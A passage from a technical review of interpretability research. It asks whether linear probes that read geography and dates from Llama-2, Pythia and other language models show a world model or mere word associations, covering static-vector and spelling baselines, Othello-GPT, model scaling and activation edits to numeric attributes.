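With $\eta^2 = 0.996$ and R² = 0.78, this gives 0.12, which matches the figure for Llama-2-7B. It also gives the matching figure for Pythia-2.8B, 0.10. The median error for Llama-2-7B is 95 years, so its probe could hardly order people who died within the same century. We would expect low correlations within centuries from either a blurred timeline or a model that sorts people into eras.

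The same calculation for latitude predicts a within-country correlation of 0.48 for Llama-2-7B and 0.34 for Pythia-2.8B. The measured values are lower, at 0.35 and 0.20, so country membership seems to matter in a way that a uniformly blurred map would not explain.

### Removing the country from the activations

Another experiment in the paper is more favourable to the map view. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything a linear function could predict from the country label, then fitted a new probe to the rest. R² for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.01 or less, but the new probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

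The two results are compatible because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. A correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of that, or about 1% of the total. Using this information would have reduced the original probe's error far less than separating countries did. Llama-2-7B therefore has more information about where towns lie within their countries than the usual score suggests. Some of it may come from regional labels in the names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which would be enough to place a town in the right part of the United States.

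Barenholtz also removed the part of the remaining activations that a linear map could predict from static word vectors, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same share of the variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So word vectors share some of the ordering within countries, but a good part of it remains after the predictable part is removed.

### One vector for each Wikipedia article

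Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a place, because "Georgia" gets the same average whether it means the country or the US state. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. This gives the two Georgias different vectors, although they are still static.

Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table compares all the representations on only these items. Half the predictions are within the median error of the truth.

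| Representation | R², places | r within countries | Median error, km | R², year of death | r within centuries | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
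| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The entity vectors' R² matches that of Pythia-2.8B for places and is statistically indistinguishable from that of Llama-2-7B for year of death. This is the paper's best evidence for the word-association view. It shows that a fixed vector can support most of the accuracy that people have taken as a sign of a world model, provided someone has already identified the place or person the name refers to.

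The entity vectors and Pythia have similar R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can offset many accurate ones. Pythia must place most towns more accurately than the entity vectors do but make some very large mistakes. A person comparing the two maps by eye might well prefer Pythia's.

The comparison also favours the static vectors in some respects. They come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the two datasets, and a language model has to infer from the name alone information that the entity vectors already contain. The items that have entity vectors are also easier for every representation. For places without one, R² for Llama-2-7B is only about 0.70. Llama-2-7B is the largest model that Barenholtz tested, so the results give little evidence of how far a much larger model might outperform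 the static vectors.

### Leaving out whole continents

All these scores come from random splits, in which the probe has seen other places from the same country. When Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, the static vectors failed just as the language models did. The table shows a single R² for the combined predictions on all five continents:

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
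| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 |

This is a harsh test. Even a probe that always predicted the average of its training data would score below zero, because that average excludes the held-out continent. Without the Americas, for example, the training data include almost no places far to the west, so the probe has to extrapolate. For Llama-2-7B, the median longitude error on places in the Americas is then 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees over all places in a random split. Latitude is easier, since most continents share a range of latitudes with others. When Asia is held out, the median latitude error there is only 6.5 degrees.

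Llama-2-7B barely improves on word vectors here. It should have done better if it had a single linear map of the whole world. It could still have a well-ordered map of each continent, with a different conversion to degrees for each.

The language models do better than the word and entity vectors when the omitted group is a block of years. R² is 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for word2vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. With random splits, the entity vectors almost matched Llama-2-7B on the same quantity. So part of what the language models add on dates may be a direction for time that generalizes slightly better from one period to another. The generalization is still limited, since a Llama-2-7B probe trained without the period after 1814 places people who died in that period a median of 337 years from the right date.

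### What the spelling of a name gives away

A probe might also score well because the answer is partly visible in the input. Garg deals with this by comparing each score with two reference points. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts. The ceiling is what the full input could predict at best. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

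$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the probe reaches the ceiling, 0 means it does no better than the simple description, and a negative value means it does worse.

For places and dates, the simple description is the number of times each run of two to four characters appears in the name. "Lyon" contains runs such as "Ly", "yon" and "Lyon". Garg trained several linear and nonlinear decoders on these counts and used whichever did best on validation data. The decoders were given no language model and no text apart from the names, so they can learn only from the probe's own training examples. If several training places begin with "Iowa's", for example, a decoder can learn roughly where another place with that prefix is.

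For world places, the floor is already 0.61. With the ceiling at 1, Llama-2-70B recovers

$$U = \frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = 0.77,$$

or 77% of the headroom. The results for all six datasets are below.

| Dataset | Spelling floor | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
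| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

At the scale of the world or the United States, the activations clearly contain geographic information that the probe could not have learned from spelling. For New York, the spelling baseline has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so Llama-2-70B scores no better than spelling and Llama-2-7B scores worse. Many names in this dataset contain a borough or a number, which can be enough to guess the area. These scores are therefore not good evidence that the models have even a weak map of the city.

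Entertainment has the lowest floor, perhaps because Gurnee and Tegmark kept each artist's works on the same side of the train-test split. A decoder cannot apply what it learned from the spelling of one artist's titles to another artist's titles. Llama-2's high score must come largely from what the model learned about the works or their creators in training.

The shares are approximate. Garg could not estimate the true ceiling for place names and set it to 1, the maximum. If some names are too ambiguous for anyone to locate, the true ceiling is lower and the model recovers more of the headroom than the table shows. But a better decoder might extract more information from spelling, which would raise the floor and lower the model's share.

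The spelling floor also matters for Barenholtz's results, because it reaches 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death, slightly above the scores for his averaged word vectors. The two tests are not quite comparable, since Garg allowed nonlinear decoders and the character counts have many more features than a word vector. Still, a probe on averaged word vectors may get part of its score by learning from the labels where words that recur in names, such as "Iowa", belong. If so, its score is weaker evidence that the vectors themselves contain geography. Entity vectors avoid most of this problem because they belong to articles and don't average over the words in a name. The case for the word-association view should therefore rest mainly on entity vectors.

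If the entity vectors' scores replace the spelling floor in Garg's formula, Llama-2-7B recovers about half the headroom for places and at most a tenth for year of death. Pythia-2.8B recovers roughly none for places and scores below the entity vectors for year of death. These scores are not floors in Garg's strict sense, because the entity vectors use information about the name's meaning that is not in the input, but they show roughly how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

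### An Othello board without flips

Garg's method gives a firmer answer for Othello-GPT, because the moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The measure here is accuracy instead of R², and the floors come from three summaries of the moves, each adding to the one before. The first contains only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed a disc on the square and how long ago. None of the summaries simulates flips, so the third is essentially the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

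The table shows how much of the headroom Garg's two linear probes recover, given their accuracies of 0.745 for black/white and 0.986 for mine/theirs.

| Summary of the moves | Floor, black/white | Share recovered | Floor, mine/theirs | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Adding recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adding who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

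The black/white probe is less accurate than the board without flips, so its accuracy of 0.745 is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of the accuracy that flips add. The baseline accuracies are almost the same under the two labellings, so mine and theirs are not just easier to guess from the moves.

As a check, Garg gave a linear probe both the third summary and the activation. Adding the activation raised accuracy by 0.18 with mine/theirs labels but made no difference with black/white labels. A nonlinear probe with black/white labels reached an accuracy of 0.89, or 45% of the headroom. Li and colleagues used much more training data, and their probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be about 90% of the same headroom.

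Llama-2's 0.911 for a map of the world and the 0.986 for an Othello board reflect different kinds of improvement over their baselines, although the scores are similar. In Othello, the improvement comes from the effect of flips, which the model must compute during the game. For place names, it can come from anything that helps to locate a place and isn't visible in the spelling, including facts that a static vector can store.

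### Replies to the baselines

Defenders of the map view can object that static vectors also reflect the world. People write about Lyon and Dijon in similar ways partly because the two cities are close together and in the same country. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) generalizes this idea by treating each sentence as a sample from a process that depends on the experiences and actions of a whole society. On this account, a model trained to predict text also implicitly models that process.

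If this is right, finding geography in word vectors may show that ordinary text contains enough information to build a rough map, and that even a simple method can extract it. This fits the theory of co-occurrence, in which compression recovers a hidden variable. The finding does not show that the geography is fake. But the argument applies to GloVe as much as to Llama-2, so anyone who uses it to defend a world model in Llama-2 has to accept a rough one in GloVe's word vectors. It also cannot explain why the language model does better. Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes don't establish that language models have world models, not that the models lack them.

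Another objection is that much of the task is working out what a name refers to, and the entity vectors come with this already done. On the places that both cover, replacing Wikipedia2Vec's word averages with its entity vectors closes between half and two thirds of the gap to Llama-2-7B. If the model gains this much by identifying the right place, it is doing something that no table of word vectors can do by itself.

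There is direct evidence that language models separate entities that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations for such entities form separate clusters. On ambiguous names, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Activations for the country of Georgia and the US state were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8. Static fastText vectors did much worse because every mention of a name gets the same vector.

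However, Sakata and colleagues gave the model whole sentences, and repeated each one so that the second mention of a name could draw on all of its context. Gurnee and Tegmark mostly gave it only a name, so the model had to represent the most likely meaning, or several possible meanings, without context to distinguish them. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for reproducing a full name from the activation at its last token. For Phi-2, a small open model, the method could do this in 93% of cases when the name appeared in context, but in only 64% when it appeared alone. How often a name occurs in text mattered more than how many tokens it has. This suggests that the models combine a name's tokens into a unit, but less reliably for obscure places.

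The language model improves on averaged word vectors in at least two ways. It identifies places more reliably, and it locates them more precisely. Even on items where entity vectors already identify the place, Llama-2-7B is about three times as precise. It is unclear whether the extra precision comes from a better organized map or just from more detailed associations, since Llama-2 learned from far more text than Wikipedia2Vec and has many more parameters. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a text could place a town with a typically French name in Chile, and a probe could then show whether the activation reflects the described location or the one the name suggests.

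Neither baseline tests whether the model uses the information. A language model could use a place's location to make predictions even if a static word vector also encodes it, or fail to use a location that only its own activations encode. The Othello edits can't be repeated on GloVe, because GloVe is a table of vectors and makes no predictions that an edit could change.

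## What changes with model size and training data

Probes are more accurate on larger language models. Where the accuracy improves could help show whether Llama-2's advantage over static vectors comes from a better organized map or from more detailed associations, which the comparison between them left open. If the map improves as models grow, a probe should get better at placing countries missing from its training data. If larger models mainly recognize more names, the probe should improve mostly on places in countries included in that data.

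### Llama-2 at three sizes

Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three were trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text, so the main difference between them is size. The table gives R² for linear probes at 60% of each model's depth. The last column shows how much the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², falls from the smallest model to the largest.

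| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Fall in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

Every score rises with each increase in model size, but some of the gains are modest. For world places, the unexplained variance falls from 0.119 to 0.089 with ten times as many parameters. The typical error depends on the square root of that variance, so it shrinks by only about 14%. The form of the encoding doesn't seem to change, since a nonlinear probe beats the linear one on world places by 0.015 to 0.020 at all three sizes.

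The percentages in the last column do not depend on how much the spelling of a name gives away. With the ceiling at 1, the share of the headroom that a probe fails to recover is

$$1 - U = \frac{1 - R^2}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}},$$

and the floor cancels when one model's value is divided by another's. A high floor makes each score less impressive without changing the proportional improvement.

The New York results still need separate treatment because neither score clearly beats the spelling floor. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But Garg points out that the larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers in the input.

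For the world as a whole, the rise in R² does not require a better map. Suppose a model recognizes a share $q$ of the places, and its activations reveal only which country each of these is in. For the rest, they reveal nothing, and the probe predicts the overall average. Differences between countries account for about 96% of the variance, so if the recognized places are distributed like the others,

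$$R^2 \approx 0.96\,q.$$

A model that recognizes 92% of the places then gets an R² of 0.88, and one that recognizes 95% gets 0.91. Recognizing three more places in every hundred would be enough to produce the whole improvement from 7B to 70B. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why we can't tell from R² alone whether a model has better recall or better geometry.

### Familiar and unfamiliar regions

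The held-out block tests give a better indication. The next table shows the average proximity error at each model size (lower is better). The first number in each pair is the error when the probe is trained on other items from the same block, and the second is the error when it is trained on none.

| Dataset and block | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
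| United States, state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City, borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.319 / 0.470 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures, century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.121 / 0.126 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Entertainment, decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.141 / 0.152 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
| Headlines, year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.223 / 0.235 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

As models get larger, the error for left-out countries falls from 0.170 to 0.156 and then rises to 0.164. If larger models arranged countries more like a real map, a probe fitted to the other countries should have become better at placing a left-out one.

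The US results show more clearly that scale improves recall more than geometry. From 7B to 70B, the error falls by 16% when the probe's training data includes other places in the same state, but by only 2% when it doesn't. For example, the larger model makes it easier to tell that a town is in Ohio once the probe has learned where Ohio is, but it barely helps the probe infer Ohio's location from the other states.

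The proximity error for countries included in the training data doesn't improve with model size, although R² does. This error is averaged over countries, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States. R² counts every place once and gives large errors the most weight, so its improvement may come from countries with many places in the dataset, or from fewer gross mistakes such as putting a town on the wrong continent.

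For headlines, the error on left-out years does fall at every step, from 0.264 to 0.235 to 0.200, but the error on included years falls even faster. As with centuries, the probe only has to fill a gap, so its error depends mostly on how much information the model has about the event's date. A model that stored dates for more events but placed them on the same timeline would give similar results, so the drop is not clear evidence of a better timeline.

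The gap between the two errors is a rough measure of how much the probe depends on having been trained on a region or period. The gap does not shrink with both increases in model size in any of the six datasets, and in four of them it is larger at 70B than at 7B. However, the errors have no confidence intervals, and differences of 0.01 may be noise. The 70B model's activations also have twice as many entries as the 7B model's, which gives the probe more capacity to memorize familiar regions.

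One result is more favorable to the map view. The extra error from testing the US-place probe on a type of place it wasn't fitted to, such as colleges, falls from 0.056 at 7B to 0.030 at 70B. So the largest model may use more similar directions for different types of place. But the extra error hardly changes for world places, and it grows from 0.081 to 0.112 for entertainment.

Gurnee and Tegmark expect the mesh they propose to be more refined in larger models, with more reference points, finer scales and a more accurate mapping from each entity to its coordinates. The block test results mostly fit the more accurate mapping, which is a form of recall, but the tests are too coarse to detect a finer mesh within countries.

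### From tiny models upward

The smallest Llama-2 model has 7 billion parameters, so results from Llama-2 don't show whether much smaller models represent geography at all. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the comparison to such models in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They took the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, put each into the question "Where is X in the world?", and fitted a ridge regression to the activations at the name's last token.

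The study covers decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT), and encoders, which attend in both directions (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual XLM-R). R² rises consistently with model size, regardless of architecture. Even with very small models, a probe can draw a recognizable world map, with the continents roughly in place.

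Scores do not depend only on size, however. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, scores as well as Pythia-1B, which is three times the size. Godey and colleagues call the strength of the BERT models unexpected. It may be because much of BERT's training text was English Wikipedia, also the source of the place names. The multilingual models do somewhat worse than others of their size, even though text in many languages should cover more of the world.

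Larger models also have wider activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To test whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its width without adding information. This made scores slightly worse, and the researchers conclude that width alone does not explain the trend.

This control is weaker than it sounds. A probe on the doubled activation has two sets of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and predicts

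$$h \cdot w_1 + h \cdot w_2 = h \cdot (w_1 + w_2).$$

It can make exactly the same predictions as the original probe and no others. The penalty on large weights is smallest when each set is half of the total $w$, which makes the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\left\|\tfrac{w}{2}\right\|^2 + \left\|\tfrac{w}{2}\right\|^2\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2.$$

Doubling the activation has the same effect as halving the penalty. The test could not have shown whether a larger model helps the probe by giving it more independent directions to combine.

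Barenholtz compared Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B more fairly by reducing each model's activations to 300 principal components. R² for latitude and longitude was 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia-2.8B, and 0.86 and 0.87 for Llama-2-7B, only slightly lower than with the full activations. For year of death, R² was 0.67 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.76 for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B's extra width therefore explains little of its advantage, though nobody has repeated this check across all the model families that Godey and colleagues tested.

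### Countries that gain less

The maps from larger models look better everywhere, including in the Southern Hemisphere. In the Pythia models, the average squared error falls for every continent as size increases. Godey and colleagues nevertheless found that errors become more unequal between countries. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If $x_i$ is the average squared error for country $i$ and there are $N$ countries, the usual definition is

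$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if the error is the same in every country, and approaches 1 if a single country accounts for all of it. (The formula printed in the paper omits the 2, which affects the scale but not the trend.)

The coefficient can rise even when the error falls for every country. For example, errors of 10 and 20 for two countries give a coefficient of 0.17. If a larger model halves both errors, the coefficient stays the same, but if it reduces them to 2 and 8, the coefficient rises to 0.30. Models seem to follow roughly this second pattern as they grow, improving proportionally more on countries they already placed well.

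Some countries may gain less because the training data names them less often. Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained, and found about 15 million matches. Probe errors tend to be lower for places in countries that the text names more often, although the correlation is mild and not statistically significant for the smallest model. The population of a place has no such correlation with its error.

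They counted country names instead of place names, because many place names are ambiguous. Fully, for example, is a town in Switzerland, and a simple count would include every use of the English word "fully". Country names are a crude substitute, since a village in a frequently mentioned country may rarely be mentioned itself.

The probe's training data could also explain this. Some countries contribute far more places than others, so the probe will fit those countries most closely, and they are probably also the ones the Pile names most often. Training the probe on the same number of places from each country would help separate a bias in the model from a bias in the probe.

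Southern places have larger errors at every model size, but the correlation between latitude and error slowly weakens as models grow. So this North–South bias can shrink even while errors become more unequal between individual countries.

### More parameters or more text

Within each family, Pythia and Llama-2, the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the improvement must come from model size. Gurnee and Tegmark tested Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found a large gap between them and the Llama-2 models. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B are almost the same size, but Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on about 2 trillion. They suspect that this difference in training data accounts for the gap.

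That seems likely, but Barenholtz's comparison of Pythia-2.8B with Llama-2-7B doesn't prove it, because the models differ in training text and in how they split names into tokens, as well as in size. His results do show that the weaker model, Pythia-2.8B, already captures the order of places within countries, and that Llama-2-7B captures it somewhat better. With country information removed, the correlations for this order were 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.55 and 0.53 in Llama-2-7B.

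A more direct study of training data concerns facts instead of coordinates. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined relations such as the one between a country and its largest city, or between a musician and an instrument. Let $s$ be a middle-layer activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and let $o$ be the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". They asked whether a single linear map works for the whole relation:

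$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

They calculated $W$ from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to $s$ on eight examples, rather than fitting it to labels as one fits a probe. They then used the map to edit $s$ and checked whether the model named a different musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that work, so a high score shows that the model's answer depends on the linear part of the activation.

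The OLMo models' training data are public, so Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in the text the model had seen by each of eight checkpoints, or saved stages of training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, more strongly than with how often either appeared alone.

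Relations became nearly linear, with a causality score above 0.9, once the two items in their pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This threshold did not depend on the stage of training, and relations above it usually had a good linear map even at the first checkpoint.

This suggests that parameters and text can partly replace each other. A larger model needs fewer mentions to reach the same point, and more text supplies more mentions. Suppose that the $r$-th most frequent place in a body of text appears $C/r$ times, a pattern that word frequencies often follow roughly. The places that appear at least $n$ times are then those with

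$$r \le \frac{C}{n}.$$

If a larger model lowers the threshold $n$ from 4,000 mentions to 1,000, four times as many places pass it. Training on four times as much text makes $C$ four times as large, which has the same effect. This is only an illustration, because the measured thresholds are averages over whole relations, not cut-offs for individual places. But it shows why we can't tell from a higher probe score whether size or text produced it.

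The result may apply to maps indirectly. Text rarely gives a town's latitude, so co-occurrence with the right answer can't directly explain why a latitude probe works. But text often mentions places together with their countries, and landmark-to-country was among the relations that Merullo and colleagues used. Because a place's country accounts for most of the variance in its coordinates, larger models' better recall of such pairs could explain much of the size trend.

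A model can recall facts that a linear readout misses, especially rare ones. When given five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data just 21 times on average. Small models might also know more places than linear probes suggest, but this is less likely to explain the results for Llama-2, because nonlinear probes had only a small advantage on world places.

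The thresholds are also tentative. Merullo and colleagues tested only three models and 24 relations, and they caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. They also did not change the training data to see whether the linear maps would change. Common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being easier to predict from context.

### When in training the map appears

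Training checkpoints could also show whether a map forms gradually. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest looking for a point in training at which a model organizes separate features for individual places into a coherent geometry. They left this to later work, and no study appears to have tracked coordinate or date probes across checkpoints.

Such a study could test the recall account at a fixed model size. If only recall improved, the error should fall for familiar countries as training continues but stay about the same for missing ones. If the model reorganized its features into a map, the error for missing countries should fall too, perhaps abruptly. Pythia and OLMo both have public checkpoints, so the study wouldn't require training a new language model.

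The results of Merullo and colleagues can't replace this test. They show when a model forms a linear map from subjects to objects, such as from landmarks to countries, but a model could have a perfect map of this kind and no information about which countries border each other.

### A trend without a fitted law

Despite the title of their paper, Godey and colleagues report a trend and do not fit a scaling law. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from quantities such as the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. For probe error, one natural form would be

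$$1 - R^2 = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other terms shrink as the model or the training data grows. Fitting the formula requires estimating five constants. It can then be tested by predicting the scores of models left out of the fit.

Llama-2 comes in only three sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. With so few points, even the exponent $\alpha$ is uncertain. If we ignore $E$ and the data term, the change from 7B to 70B gives an exponent of about 0.13 for world places, 0.27 for entertainment and 0.09 for New York. If 0.04 of the variance in world places can never be explained, perhaps because some names are ambiguous, the exponent for world places rises to 0.21.

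The 13B model's results give little support for one simple curve. For entertainment, a power law through the results for the smallest and largest models predicts that 18.0% of the variance should be unexplained at 13B, but the actual figure is 19.4%. For headlines, the equivalent prediction is 37.7%, and the actual figure is 35.5%. Both errors are small, but the prediction is too low for entertainment and too high for headlines. A curve with three free constants could fit any three such points, so a close fit would not be good evidence for it.

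Adding other model families gives more data points, but the families differ in training text, tokenizer, architecture and training objective as well as size. BERT-Large's score shows that these differences can matter as much as a threefold change in size. It is therefore reasonable to expect a larger model in the same family to give a better probe, but not to predict its R² or extrapolate the trend to models many times larger than Llama-2-70B.

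### Models since 2023

The models in these size comparisons of space and time probes all date from 2023 or earlier. No comparable series on open models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, although researchers still probe for space and time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces to the activations of Llama-2-7B, using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. Chu and colleagues probe newer GPT, Qwen and Gemma models, but they compare ways of tuning them for geography and use nonlinear probes. Neither paper shows whether the size trend continues.

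Tests of what newer models write are only indirect evidence about their representations, but they mostly suggest that recall improves most with size. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared 23 open models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. Scores on questions that require stored facts rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of size as scores on tests of vocabulary, grammar and meaning. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because most of the language tasks offer two choices, so even a very weak model scores near 50% and has less room to improve.

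Training still matters in these models when they are nearly the same size. OLMo-2-32B scored 0.58 on stored facts and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.43, although Qwen scored higher for language. The gap of 0.15 is close to half the range from the weakest model to the strongest.

Geography benchmarks show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on was further behind the larger GPT-OSS models on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. Again, these models differ in family as well as size. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) compares Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. When the models had to draw a box around a place from memory, the larger model's boxes overlapped better with the true areas (an F1 score of 0.195 against 0.137), but it scored no better on the reasoning task.

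In the same paper, the larger model was no better at giving the locations of places, despite having nearly six times as many parameters. When the models had to give a single point, the average error was 215 km for the smaller model and 217 km for the larger. The larger model's boxes were also further from the true locations on average, at 264 km against 222 km. These results don't rule out an improvement that a probe would find, because a model may encode a location more accurately than its answers show.

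## Entity attributes, and whether models use what probes find

Probes alone can't show whether a language model uses what they find, but attributes such as a person's birth year or a town's population allow a direct test. Researchers can read these attributes from the activation at the last token of a name, as with latitude, and can also ask the model for them. If they edit the activation to make the encoded birth year later, and the model then gives a later year, its answer must depend on something the edit changed.

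### Predicting the model's own answer

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) ran this test on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of six attributes, they sampled 1,000 well-known entities and asked the models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the activation at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. Their regression uses this activation to predict the number in the model's answer, whether or not that number is correct. This suits a test of whether the model uses the encoding, because an encoding it uses should match its answers even when they are wrong.

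The method is partial least squares. Let $X$ hold the activations, one row per entity, and let $y$ hold the model's answers, both with their averages subtracted. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most closely with the answers:

$$w_1 = \frac{X^\top y}{\|X^\top y\|}.$$

The method removes what this component explains and repeats the step on the remainder. After $k$ components, the prediction is

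$$\hat y = XWc,$$

where $W$ has one column per component and $c$ holds $k$ coefficients. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries.

| Attribute | Best R² | Components used | Components for 95% of the best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
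| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

In all four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best R². When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or replaced the activations with random ones, the regression did not make useful predictions.

The product $Wc$ is a single vector, so the finished regression predicts the birth year from one direction, however many components it took to find it. These counts therefore don't mean that the model stores birth years in seven dimensions. Heinzerling and Inui contrast their counts with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark needed for places and dates. But partial least squares uses the labels at every step, while principal component analysis doesn't use them, so the smaller counts are not evidence of a simpler encoding.

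### Moving a birth year

To edit an attribute, Heinzerling and Inui took one component's direction $u_k$ and added a multiple of it to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha u_k.$$

They did this in five neighbouring layers and on up to four tokens around the end of the name, using 80 values of $\alpha$ from strongly negative to strongly positive. They then recorded the answers for 100 entities they had not used to fit the regression.

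Without an edit, Llama-2-13B correctly gives 1902 as Popper's year of birth. As the edit along the fifth component gets stronger, the answer moves to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. In the other direction, it falls to 1882 and then 1880. Editing along the first component, which varies most closely with the answers, works less well. Negative edits take the answer down to 1619, then up to 1888, and finally to 1815. The direction that best predicts an answer is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

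The model's answers about population change in much larger jumps. It gives 40,000 for the German town of Zittau, but the first small step towards "larger" raises this to 10 million. Further steps produce 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and 7.5 billion, roughly that of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answer jumps between numbers that are common in the training text.

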